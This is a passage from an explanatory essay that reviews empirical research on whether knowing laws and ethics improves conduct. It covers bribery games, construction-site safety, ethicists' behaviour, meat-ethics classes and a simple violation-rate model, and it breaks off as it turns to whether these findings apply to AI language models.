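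Low attendance doesn't explain the result, because 77% of the players offered training attended at least one session. The training also didn't noticeably change students' attitudes to corruption or their moral views. The researchers did not test whether it improved their knowledge of the rules. The course was mostly about ethical choices, and law students presumably already knew that bribery was illegal.

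#### Did the message about peers work?

Grabher-Meyer argues that the message worked on first-year students by changing what they thought was normal. Some students who received it expected fewer of their peers to help with bribes. They were mistaken, since the training hadn't made their peers more honest, but the belief may have led these students to behave more honestly themselves.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The reductions of 25 and 21 points were significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. The comparison group included about 27 first-year students, so 25 points amounts to roughly seven people. All three treatments also appeared to reduce bribery among first-year students and increase it among older ones. This pattern could arise if the comparison group happened to have unusually many first-year students who would help with a bribe and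 unusually few older students who would.

An earlier analysis of the experiment, *Right in the Middle* (Borcan, Grabher-Meyer and colleagues, 2023), reported that training significantly changed attitudes, but reduced corrupt behaviour only when trained students knew they were playing alongside others who had been trained. In the later analysis, the training did not change attitudes, and the message seemed to affect first-year students whether or not they had been offered training. The findings changed so much between drafts that a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

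The message may also have revealed what the researchers wanted. The game's instructions used neutral words such as "payment", but the message mentioned anti-corruption training. A student could have concluded from it that helping with a bribe was the wrong answer, even if her view of her peers didn't change.

Other evidence on integrity training is more favourable. In *Anti-corruption and integrity training*, Zinnbauer (2023) considers it well established that such training can work, but acknowledges that its efficacy is not fully understood. Grabher-Meyer cites a study of traffic police in Ghana in which training had a lasting effect on officers' attitudes and individual behaviour. But its effect on their work, measured by outcomes such as the number of traffic violations they sent to court, faded after three months. Officers may find it hard to stay honest when they return to colleagues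 who take bribes.

### Builders who followed rules they did not know

People can follow a rule they have never heard of, so lawbreaking need not be widespread even if written policies and training often fail to teach rules. Li Na, a legal anthropologist working with van Rooij on the C-LAB project, watched 183 workers at three building sites in a Chinese provincial capital and then interviewed them. Chinese law required them to wear helmets, use safety ropes at height and follow safe procedures for electricity. Li saw 152 of them comply and 31 break a rule.

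Only 14 of the 152 workers who complied knew the rules existed, and even they couldn't say whether the rules came from the state or the company. The other 138 described what they did as a habit among workers. Most of those who complied said the equipment protected them. Workers who didn't comply mentioned sweat inside their helmets or the trouble of repeatedly untying a rope to move along a platform. Fear of punishment can't explain much of the compliance, since only about 14% of the workers thought they would probably be punished if caught.

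The figures are weak evidence of a link between knowing the rules and complying with them. All 14 workers who knew of the rules complied, compared with 138 of the 169 who didn't (82%). If knowledge were irrelevant, all 14 would still comply by chance about 7% of the time. The figures may also exaggerate the link, because a worker whom a researcher has just seen without a helmet has a reason to say that wearing one is a personal choice rather than admit there is a rule.

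The site managers knew much more law than the workers, and they used some of that knowledge to look compliant. The official inspection standard covered 189 items, but inspectors usually concentrated on a few areas and issued nothing stronger than warnings. Before one inspection, staff spent a week filling 25 empty boxes with safety records, including certificates with backdated signatures. Shortly before an inspection at another site, managers fined five workers for not wearing helmets, but safety lapsed again once the inspectors left.

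The workers complied because the rules matched what they already thought was safe, but a rule about how long to keep inspection records would not match any such belief.

### Routines and intermediaries

Organisations can also build less obvious rules into daily work. Huising and Silbey (2018) describe in *From Nudge to Culture and Back Again* how companies make legal requirements routine through prompts to individuals, formal procedures, working relationships and shared culture. Employees then need to know the procedure, but not the law behind it.

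Suppose a sales assistant wants to pay a customs official's hotel bill. The company's payment system sends every expense for a public official to the legal department, where a lawyer rejects it. The assistant has complied with anti-bribery law without knowing what it forbids, because the system routinely sends such payments to someone who does. Similarly, workers can comply with tax law without knowing it when their employers withhold tax from their wages.

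The Chinese sites are better evidence for the role of habit than for the role of intermediaries. An intermediary's knowledge of the law is of little use if nobody has to listen to them, and the safety managers had little authority over the subcontractors' foremen. The foremen controlled the workers directly and could ignore instructions or retaliate. One manager said that if he fined a foreman 500 yuan, the team might quietly waste 5,000 yuan of building material.

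Routines also fail in situations their designers did not foresee. If the sales assistant pays the hotel in cash and claims the money back as "travel", the legal department never sees the payment, whether she wanted to save time or avoid the lawyers.

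## Whether ethics professors behave better

Ethicists, philosophy professors who specialise in ethics, spend decades studying how people ought to behave. If knowledge of norms improves conduct, they should behave unusually well. They are also easier to compare with their colleagues than lawyers are. An ethicist and a historian at the same university use the same library and get similar emails from students. Lawyers who failed the bar exam may end up in different jobs from those who passed, which makes their conduct harder to compare.

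Moral expertise differs from knowledge of the law. A court can settle whether an employer in Missouri may fire someone out of dislike, but no authority can settle whether eating meat is wrong. Ethicists mostly know the arguments on each side of such questions. An ethicist may also decide that a common moral rule is mistaken and stop following it, while a lawyer who thinks a statute is unjust still knows that it is the law. Research on ethicists is therefore only indirect evidence about whether people who know the law obey it. It tests the broader idea that people who think hard about norms are better at following them.

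### Missing books and unpaid fees

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, began by studying library theft. In *Do ethicists steal more books?* (2009), he searched the online catalogues of 32 academic libraries for 275 fairly obscure philosophy books, which mainly specialists would borrow. Among copies that were off the shelf, 66 of 778 ethics books (8.5%) were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 52 of 910 other philosophy books (5.7%). Classic ethics books from before 1900 were about twice as likely to be missing as other classics.

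Law students don't seem to explain the difference. When Schwitzgebel left out books held largely by law libraries, the figures were 8.3% for ethics books and 5.7% for other philosophy books, according to Bioethics Today's *Of Course Ethics Books Are the Most Stolen Philosophy Books*. But library catalogues don't record who took a missing book, and graduate students borrow obscure ethics books too. The 95% confidence interval for the original difference is wide, from 0.3 to 5.2 percentage points. These results are weak evidence that ethicists steal more books than their colleagues, and better evidence that they don't steal much less.

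Paying conference fees is probably the closest of these measures to a legal duty. The American Philosophical Association (APA) expected conference speakers to pay a modest registration fee, but until recently it could not enforce this. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) reports that 74% of participants in ethics sessions paid between 2006 and 2008, compared with 76% in other sessions. About a quarter of each group did not pay a small fee that nobody was likely to collect, much as some taxpayers don't declare income that nobody else reports.

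### What professors said and what they did

For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust sent a survey in early 2009 to 980 professors in five US states. Of these, 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments replied. Respondents first rated various actions on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good". They then answered questions about their own behaviour on eight issues: membership of academic societies, voting, contact with their mothers, eating meat, organ and blood donation, replying to students, charity, and honesty in answering the survey.

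The table pairs opinions with behaviour on the four matters where the groups' opinions differed most. "Meat" means the meat of mammals.

| Opinion or reported behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating meat is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate meat at the last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Not registering as an organ donor is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
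| Registered as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Regularly donating blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| A typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
| Gave at least 3% of income in 2008 | 66% | 42% | 63% |

Ethicists held stricter views on all four issues, but they behaved much like at least one of the other groups. They were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, yet the shares who had eaten it the night before differed by only eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

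Meat may still be a partial exception. About 27% of ethicists reported eating none, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 13% of other professors. People who ate a little meat seem to have understated how much. Of those who reported one meat meal a week, 21% had eaten meat the previous evening, but at most one in seven would have if their reports were accurate. Only two of the 110 people who claimed to eat no meat had eaten it the previous evening, so the figures for strict vegetarians look more reliable.

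Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some survey answers directly. State records showed that ethicists, other philosophers and other professors each voted about 1.1 times a year on average. The researchers also sent the professors three emails that seemed to come from students. On average, ethicists who had completed the survey answered 1.9 of these emails, other philosophers 1.8 and other professors 1.9. Of 122 professors who said they replied to every student email, only 31% answered all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised.

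Ethicists were also no more honest in their survey answers. Among philosophers who weren't on the APA's membership list, 44% of ethicists and 39% of the others said they were members. In each group of philosophers, 56% gave at least one suspicious answer in the survey. Those who gave two or more rated dishonesty in surveys as morally worse than the other philosophers did.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also gave each professor a point for behaving well on each of seven measures. Ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and other professors 4.5.

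Any advantage could be too small for a single measure to detect, so Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined 17 measures from all their research, including the library books, conference fees and emails. On average, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Pooling all 18,045 observations gives a difference of 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats repeated observations of the same people as independent, but a large difference in this kind of behaviour is still unlikely.

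### German-speaking professors

In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a similar survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again reported behaving no better than their colleagues on most issues, and on some they held more lenient views. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists were both more likely to condemn and less likely to report doing, as Klugman points out in *Are ethicists more or less ethical*.

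This replication matters because Schwitzgebel, Rust and their colleagues had done all the earlier research. But Schönegger and Wagner did not check the answers against independent records, so the vegetarianism result depends on self-reports. The American and German-speaking samples differed more from each other in meat-eating than ethicists differed from other professors within either sample. Where and when professors live may therefore influence what they eat more than whether they study ethics does.

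### Objections to the research

Klugman, a bioethicist, objects that the survey's list of behaviours is arbitrary. Phoning your mother and paying dues to an academic society are minor compared with fraud, harassment or violence, which ethicists could be much better at avoiding. Schwitzgebel and Rust accept that their measures were convenient and easy to count, and that they didn't examine, for example, how gently ethicists speak to their children. Schwitzgebel has also looked at something far more serious, which German professors joined the Nazi party in the 1930s, and found no sign that ethicists did better. That evidence is preliminary, and serious wrongdoing remains the biggest gap in this research.

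Klugman also objects that the answers may lack context. Someone may not have phoned their mother because she is dead, or may not have given blood because US rules excluded gay men. But the researchers excluded people with deceased mothers from the analysis of recent contact, and respondents could say that they weren't eligible to give blood. Self-report is a more serious problem, but exaggeration would make ethicists falsely appear to behave the same as their colleagues only if ethicists exaggerated less, and the direct checks found no sign of this.

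Another concern is that professors may behave so well that ethicists have little room to do better. This is true of voting, since about 96% of the professors with available records voted in the 2008 presidential election, compared with 62% of eligible Americans. But a quarter of philosophers didn't pay their conference fees, and about 40% of student emails got no reply, so ethicists had room to do better in both cases. Comparing professors with one another also can't show whether a university education improves conduct, because they all have one.

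Klugman adds that most bioethicists don't have a doctorate in philosophy, so the surveys left out many people who apply ethics in hospitals. The findings therefore cover only philosophers, though not all of them work on abstract theory. The American survey included 109 applied ethicists, who study subjects such as abortion and global poverty, and they behaved no better than the other ethicists. Only a fairly large difference would show up in a group of that size.

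### Why expertise might not improve behaviour

Rust and Schwitzgebel discuss five explanations without choosing among them. One comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people mostly act on intuition and emotion and think of reasons afterwards. Ethicists are good at thinking of reasons, so their moral views should fit their existing habits unusually well. The voting results match this prediction. The groups voted equally often, but the correlation between a person's opinion of voting and their voting record was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors. With charity, however, the correlation between opinions and reported giving was weakest for ethicists, at 0.33, and strongest for professors outside philosophy, at 0.62. Meat is also hard for this theory to explain, because people looking for reasons to keep eating it would be unlikely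 to conclude that eating it is wrong.

Ethicists may instead improve only on the questions they study. A philosopher who writes about animal suffering might give up beef but answer emails no more reliably than before. The vegetarianism results, particularly the German ones, support this idea. So does a study of litter at APA conferences, where 2 of 67 people at environmental ethics sessions left rubbish behind, compared with 12% at other sessions. But at the usual rate, about eight of the 67 would have done so, so the difference is only six people. Tidy people may also be more likely to study environmental ethics. A better test would follow philosophers from before they chose a specialty.

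Moral reasoning may also help people decide what they can get away with. Rust and Schwitzgebel describe someone sitting on the couch while their spouse washes the dishes, who knows it would be better to help and wonders only whether they have to. Careful reasoning might sometimes get them off the couch and sometimes let them stay there with a clear conscience. Ethicists would then do fewer things that are wrong, without doing more good. This could explain the results on charity and blood donation, which many people see as optional. It is less convincing for conference fees and library books, because ethicists did no better there even though most people would say that paying the fees and returning the books are duties.

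Perhaps ethicists behaved worse than others before they studied ethics. People with weak moral intuitions might take up ethics because they are puzzled by what others find obvious, and then reason their way up to average. If so, ethicists should do worse than their colleagues in everyday matters where intuition is a good guide, such as courtesy. But audiences at ethics sessions talked during presentations about as often as other audiences, roughly once per hundred person-hours, and left behind about as many cups. None of the studies measured ethicists' earlier behavior, so this explanation remains largely untested.

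Finally, reflection might make people behave better in some cases and worse in others. An ethicist might persuade herself to vote, but also to keep a library book. The book study fits this account, but if this were the main explanation, there should be clear gains on some measures and clear losses on others. Instead, most of the 17 comparisons were close to a tie. Good and bad effects would be unlikely to cancel out so often within a single kind of behaviour.

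The idea that expertise helps only with the questions someone studies seems the most promising of the five, because it can explain why vegetarianism is an exception. It also fits what happened when philosophers taught students about the ethics of meat.

### A class that changed what students bought

Until recently there was very little evidence on whether ethics classes affect behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, but they were too few for a firm conclusion.

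Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether ethics classes change what students do, using four large philosophy courses in California. Some students read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, with an optional 11-minute video. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Beforehand, Cokelet and Singer expected the students who studied the meat article to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because of the results for ethicists.

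The researchers then examined receipts from campus restaurants for 495 students, concentrating on purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals. Among students in the meat classes, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 51.6% to 45.3%. In the charity classes it went from 51.6% to 51.9%. The estimated effect is therefore:

(45.3 − 51.6) − (51.9 − 51.6) = −6.6 percentage points

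Students did not know which topic their discussion group would cover. In the spring, the university's enrolment system assigned most of them to groups more or less at random, but the autumn allocation was looser. All the teaching assistants for the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students may have responded to their example rather than to the arguments. The researchers also gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10% of those who used them chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, whichever class they had taken. This is evidence against a large effect, but two-thirds of the vouchers went unused.

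*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second study, in which every class covered meat ethics and most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among 113 students with usable receipts. That share barely changed among 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The comparison is weaker than in the first study, because students who choose philosophy may differ from those who don't. But meat purchases also fell among students whose teaching assistants ate meat, so a vegetarian teacher doesn't seem to be necessary for the drop.

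In the second study, the researchers also showed film from factory farms to about half of the classes, varying this within courses. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases in the classes that saw the film and from 30% to 25% in those that didn't. The reduction without the film was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), so there is weaker evidence that reading and discussion alone reduce meat purchases.

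#### What the students learned

The classes changed opinions as well as purchases. In the first study, 43% of students in the meat classes agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity classes. But the correlation between this opinion and buying meat afterwards was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Some students may have bought less meat because the article disgusted them, or because their classmates made vegetarian food seem normal. Others may already have thought eating meat was wrong and used the class as a reason to start acting on that belief.

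The same kind of teaching did not work for charity. After reading that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save lives, students were less inclined to say they would avoid expensive luxuries than students in the meat classes were. The article may have led them to count more things as luxuries, or they may have found it too demanding, since giving up restaurant meals is much harder than choosing a cheese sandwich instead of a chicken one.

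The change was modest, and it may not last. Very few students became vegetarians. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found no sign that the effect faded over several weeks, but they describe a study by Jalil and others that followed 215 economics students for an academic year. After about 55 minutes on the climate and health effects of eating meat, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned almost to its earlier level.

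If one class can change what students eat, it is odd that a career in ethics doesn't have a greater effect. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that professors went through any such change as undergraduates and are now unlikely to change further. That could explain why ethicists behave like other philosophers, but they should still behave better than chemists who never studied philosophy. Schwitzgebel has suggested that people mostly try to be about as good as those around them. A class discussion may change what students think their peers do, but an ethicist who reads another article still has the same colleagues. This would also explain why employees' beliefs about what was normal predicted their behaviour in the bribery game.

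### Young offenders and psychopathic prisoners

Professors all reason about morality at a fairly high level, so comparing them with one another could miss a link between moral reasoning and conduct that exists in the wider population. *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents* (Stams, Brugman and colleagues, 2006) pooled 50 studies comparing young offenders with other young people. Most such research ranks the reasons people give for their moral judgements. For example, a boy who says stealing is wrong because he might get caught is at a lower stage than one who mentions the harm to the victim.

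Young offenders reasoned at a lower stage than other young people, by an average of 0.76 standard deviations. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the average offender scores below about 78% of non-offenders. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, intelligence and social background. It was larger for offenders in custody, which may mean that serious offenders reason less well, or that life in an institution holds back their development. Offending could also affect reasoning, if young people adopt excuses for what they have done. These tests measure how people justify their judgements, and a boy at the lowest stage still knows that stealing is against the law.

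Research on psychopathy separates moral knowledge from motivation more clearly. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by a lack of remorse and empathy and by persistent antisocial behaviour. In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal history. All three groups gave similar answers about what was permissible. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest difference, and dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several others differ greatly from ordinary crime.

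In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) used a simpler task, asking 109 prisoners to distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves, such as hitting someone, from acts that only break a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to work. Prisoners had to choose between the categories, so they couldn't make a good impression by calling everything seriously wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. A prisoner who passes this test may still assault someone because he doesn't care about the victim's pain, and teaching him that assault is wrong would only repeat what he already knows.

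## When knowledge changes conduct and when it does not

Tax training in Rwanda made new businesses about 30% more likely to file a return, whereas written anti-bribery policies made no measurable difference in a technology company. These results are compatible because the effect of legal knowledge depends on why people break the rule. A shopkeeper who has never heard of tax returns won't file one, but most employees can guess that they shouldn't bribe an official.

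### The human evidence side by side

The last column of the table judges how well each design supports the claim that knowledge or teaching changed conduct.

| People and study | Knowledge or teaching | Conduct | Size of the link | Support for a causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish cyclists (Brandt and colleagues) | Belief about the phone ban | Ever used a phone while cycling | 1.92 times the odds among those who thought there was no ban | Weak: some may have learned of the ban by breaking it |
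| California lawyers (Anderson and Muller) | Bar exam score, estimated from law school | Public discipline over 35 years | 8.8% at a score of 1440, 3.7% at 1552.5 | Weak: careers could explain it |
| Lawyers in four states (Rozema) | New bar exam requirement | Public sanctions within 25 years | 3.9% with the exam, 5.1% without | Moderate: other licensing rules changed too |
| Investment advisers (Kowaleski and colleagues) | More exam questions on rules and ethics | Recorded misconduct | A quarter less likely | Fairly strong, but the candidates may have differed |
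| French offenders (Ouss and Philippe) | Experience of a new sentencing law | Later offences of the kind it covered | 11% fewer | Moderate: harsher punishment came with the knowledge |
| Police in England (Miller and colleagues) | Training in search law | Recorded searches | No clear change | Strong, but knowledge rose only slightly |
| New businesses in Rwanda (Mascagni and colleagues) | Tax training | Filing a return | About 30% more likely | Moderate: willing owners may have been likelier to attend |
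| Technology company employees (Koebis and colleagues) | Written anti-bribery policies | Bribery game | No effect | Strong for the policies, but knowledge did not rise |
| Ukrainian law students (Grabher-Meyer) | Integrity training | Bribery game | 1 point more bribery (from 17 less to 19 more) | Strong design, imprecise result |
| Chinese builders (Li Na) | Awareness that safety rules exist | Observed safety at work | 14 of 14 complied, against 138 of 169 | Weak: very few knew |
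| Philosophers (Schwitzgebel and Rust) | Specialising in ethics | 17 everyday measures | Broke norms 30.1% of the time, against 31.0% | Weak: people choose their specialty |
| California students (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | One class on the ethics of meat | Campus food purchases | 6.6 points less meat | Fairly strong |

Seven of the twelve studies used an exam, a course or an academic specialty as a proxy for knowledge instead of testing what people knew. The randomized trials of police training and company policies did test knowledge, but it rose only slightly in one and not at all in the other. No study in the table substantially raised legal knowledge in a randomly chosen group and then recorded whether that group broke the law. The research on American police has a similar gap, because Memory and Smith's test and Gould and Mastrofski's observations covered different officers.

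### A simple model

Let k be the probability that a person recognises that a rule applies to what they are doing. Let a be the violation rate among people who don't recognise the rule, and b the rate among people who do. Then:

total violations = (1 − k)a + kb

Suppose a rule is broken by 40% of people who don't recognise it and 30% of people who do. If half of people recognise the rule, the overall violation rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 30% = 35%. If a campaign raises that share to 90% and the two rates stay the same, the overall rate falls to 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 30% = 31%. Even if everyone recognised the rule, 30% would still break it. The change in the overall rate always equals the difference between the two groups' rates multiplied by the change in the share who recognise the rule, which for this campaign is −10 × 0.4 = −4 percentage points. More knowledge therefore reduces violations only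 if people who recognise the rule break it less often than people who don't.

The model also shows that ignorance causes only some of the violations by people who don't know a rule. When k = 0.5, 100 people commit 35 violations, and the 50 who don't recognise the rule commit 20 of them. Since b is 30%, 15 of those 50 would have broken the rule anyway, so ignorance accounts for only five of the 35 violations. Likewise, some police officers who are mistaken about search law might still search unlawfully if their mistakes were corrected.

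If the two rates are swapped, so that a = 0.30 and b = 0.40, the same campaign raises violations from 35% to 39%. This can happen when knowledge helps people evade a rule. For example, self-employed Americans can learn what income to report to get the largest tax credit.

### Four kinds of case

When people break a rule because they don't know it, a is high and b is much lower. Tax filing in Rwanda is the clearest example, because nobody files a return by accident. Suppose that nobody who is unaware of the duty files (a = 100%), and that 20% of people who know about it still don't file (b = 20%). To raise filing from 46% to 60%, training would have to raise k, the share who know about the duty, from 57.5% to 75%. That 17.5-point increase in k would reduce violations by 14 points, whereas a 40-point increase in the first example reduced them by only four.

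When people violate a rule by choice, a and b are both high and close together. About a quarter of speakers at philosophy conferences didn't pay the registration fee, and explaining the fee to them again would probably have changed little. Such conduct improves only if something lowers b. In New York, officers made fewer fruitless stops once they had to give supervisors written reasons. When employers withhold tax, their workers have little chance to evade it.

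Perceived risk also affects behaviour. *Country Perceptions Shape Transnational Bribery and its Deterrence* (Siol, Dorrough and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 4,081 people in 20 countries, found that expectations about corruption and punishment predicted bribery. The anti-corruption research programme GI ACE argues that new anti-bribery laws can't work as intended unless the people they target have accurate beliefs about enforcement, so authorities should publicise enforcement. An official can know such a law thoroughly and still take bribes because he expects nobody to enforce it.

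However, a lower b helps only where people recognise the rule. If k is 0.5, a threat that cuts b by ten points reduces total violations by five points. This is partly why *Using behavioral ethics to curb corruption* (Feldman, 2017) recommends spending on detection rather than on heavier penalties. People who don't think of their conduct as corrupt are unlikely to weigh the punishment for it.

Where people comply out of habit or because of a norm, a and b are both low. The Chinese builders mostly wore helmets without knowing that any rule required it. Their figures give k = 0.08, a = 18% and b = 0. The estimate of b comes from only 14 workers, so the true value may be no lower than a. The figures therefore don't establish that teaching everyone the rules would end violations, as b = 0 would imply.

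Finally, b is higher than a when people use knowledge for gain. Managers at the same building sites knew what inspectors would look for, and staff filled empty boxes with backdated safety records. The Chinese lawyers who evaded tax knew which payments would leave a trace.

The same course can have opposite effects on different people. Suppose that learning a tax rule lowers the violation rate from 40% to 20% among employees and raises it from 20% to 40% among an equal number of sole traders. The overall rate stays at 30%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that knowledge made no difference, although it changed the conduct of both groups.

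### Why an exam score can predict conduct without affecting it

An exam score can predict discipline even if a and b are equal for every lawyer, as long as low scorers end up in riskier jobs. Levin reports that lawyers in solo and small-firm practice receive over 90% of all discipline but make up less than half of the profession. Their discipline rate is therefore at least nine times that of other lawyers.

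Suppose that 9% of lawyers in small practices and 1% of other lawyers face discipline during their careers, and that exam scores make no difference within either group. If 70% of low scorers and 40% of high scorers work in small practices, their discipline rates are:

low scorers: 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 1% = 6.6%

high scorers: 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.2%

Low scorers face discipline more than one and a half times as often, though legal knowledge has not contributed to the difference. Differences in opportunity for misconduct could explain some of it. Anderson and Muller note that many lawyers at elite firms probably never handle billing, so they have little chance to mix a client's money with their own.

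But practice size probably can't explain the whole gap in California, where people who had failed the exam faced discipline more than three times as often as those who passed at the first attempt. If half of lawyers worked in small practices, including everyone who had failed (a fifth of the profession), the rates above would mean that 9% of those who had failed and 4% of first-time passers faced discipline, a ratio of 2.25. Even if nobody outside small practices ever faced discipline, the ratio would be only about 2.7. Something else must contribute, such as the type of law people practise, their habits or their legal knowledge.

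Personality could plausibly explain a link between exam scores and law-abiding conduct. According to research that Levin summarises, low conscientiousness is the best predictor of theft and rule-breaking at work. Conscientious students presumably also revise more, so they would tend to have both higher scores and cleaner records. Cheating would weaken the link, because it can raise students' marks, and those who cheat at college are also more likely to be dishonest at work.

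In an article excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Rozema asks how much the lawyers who fail the exam at least once overlap with those whose character worries the licensing authorities and those who later face discipline. If the same people appear in all three groups, failing the exam may mostly reflect a character problem that better legal knowledge wouldn't fix.

### People choose what to learn

The model is easy to misuse with survey data. People who know a rule may differ in other ways from people who don't, so a researcher may be wrong to use the two groups' measured violation rates as b and a, respectively.

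Imagine 50 careful people, who break a rule 20% of the time, and 50 careless people, who break it 50% of the time. Knowing the rule doesn't change how often either group breaks it, but 80% of the careful people have learned it, compared with 20% of the careless.

| | Careful people | Careless people | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the rule | 8 violations by 40 people | 5 violations by 10 people | 26% |
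| Don't know the rule | 2 violations by 10 people | 20 violations by 40 people | 44% |

The researcher would set the violation rate at 0.44 for people who don't know the law (a) and 0.26 for people who do (b), and predict that a campaign raising the share who know it (k) from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut violations from 35% to about 28%. In fact, violations would stay at 35%, because the campaign would inform careless people without making them careful.

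The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Someone who plans to hide income has a reason to find out which payments the tax office can see, so well-informed taxpayers may evade more tax even if their knowledge didn't cause the evasion. Chetty and colleagues' research on people who moved house largely avoids this problem, because few people choose a neighbourhood in order to learn about a tax credit.

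### When the violation rates change

The model treats a and b as fixed, but teaching a rule may also change how people feel about it. Suppose a course raises k from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers b from 0.30 to 0.25. Violations fall from 35% to 26.5%, and more than half of the improvement comes from the drop in b. This might have happened to the investment advisers, who were less likely to commit even fraud and theft after studying for an exam with more ethics content.

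A bad course could increase violations. If police instructors who dislike a court ruling teach recruits both to know it and to resent it, and b rises to 0.36 as a result, violations rise to 36.4% even though far more recruits know the law.

The rates can also change long after training ends. Levin notes that lawyers who have been disciplined often report depression, alcohol abuse, or a family or financial crisis, which often began years after they joined the profession. A lawyer who takes money from a client's account during a divorce at 50 may know the rule against it as well as he did at 25. Such later problems limit how well any exam at the start of a career can predict misconduct.

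van Rooij (2020) argues in *Homo Juridicus* that people respond to others when deciding whether to comply, rather than deciding individually. Suppose each person's violation rate moves by half a point for every one-point change in the rate around them. The campaign in the first example cuts violations by four points directly. When people notice the improvement, they cut their own violations by another two points, then by one, and so on. The reductions add up to eight points, so the rate falls from 35% to 27% rather than 31%. This assumes people notice the improvement. If they still think everyone else breaks the rule, they have no reason to cut their own violations.

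### Knowing a rule but not applying it to yourself

Recognition requires a person both to know a rule and to see that it covers their own conduct. If r is the probability that someone knows the rule, and q is the probability that a person who knows it sees that it covers their conduct, then k = r × q. With r = 0.8, q = 0.5, and the original values of a and b, k is 0.4 and violations are 36%. Teaching the rule to everyone would raise k only to 0.5 and lower violations to 35%. If everyone who already knew the rule saw that it covered their conduct, k would rise to 0.8 and violations would fall to 32%.

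Legal exams are a poor measure of q, because they usually ask about other people's conduct and candidates gain nothing by excusing it. In real life, the person deciding whether a rule applies may lose money if it does. Feldman gives the example of an official who promotes a good employee whose uncle donated to the official's campaign. The official may know the rules on conflicts of interest and still believe he acted only on merit. He would probably see the problem sooner if a rival had made the same promotion.

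Vague rules make this easier. In an experiment by Feldman, Amos Schurr and Doron Teichman, participants interpreted the word "reasonable" in a hypothetical contract differently depending on how the interpretation would affect their gains or losses. Psychologists call this use of ambiguity to rationalise self-interest elastic justification. The self-serving interpretation may be sincere, in which case q is low, or an excuse from someone who knows better, in which case the violation belongs in b. Paying participants to predict accurately how a neutral judge would read the contract could help tell the two apart, because those who were only making excuses should then give a less self-serving answer.

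Feldman and Eliran Halali tested a subtler conflict of interest. They asked people who worked for a survey firm to review a research institution, and told some of them that the institution might hire them later. Those participants gave more favourable reviews, but they didn't give their highest ratings to the researchers, who would presumably decide whom to hire. Feldman concludes that people are biased only as far as they can still think of themselves as ethical. Alternatively, the participants may have thought open flattery would look suspicious.

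In the same experiment, explicit reminders of which actions were legal and moral worked, but a word-completion exercise that hinted at morality and deterrence did not. Participants read the explicit reminders shortly before writing their reviews, whereas a lawyer may face a conflict of interest decades after studying the rules for an exam. The result suggests that telling people the rule when they need it can raise q, although the reminders might also have made participants worry about being caught.

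Feldman recommends specific rules over general standards, but acknowledges that they can have unintended effects. A limit of €50 on gifts leaves less to argue about than a ban on "excessive" ones, but it may also encourage people to give presents worth €49. A clear rule also doesn't guarantee an honest decision. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2025) asked referees to award a bonus to workers who scored above a set threshold. They found that both bribes and lobbying distorted the judgement of the referees, who knew the rule but had a reason to favour one of the workers it applied to.

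## Whether the human findings carry over to AI systems

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many legal questions at least as well as lawyers do. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Anyone who takes such results as a sign that these systems will also act lawfully is assuming that AI systems resemble people in some way, usually without saying how. So is anyone who concludes, from the weak link between legal knowledge and conduct in people, that the results don't help predict how AI will behave.

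### Two inferences with a shared premise

The optimistic inference has three premises and a conclusion:

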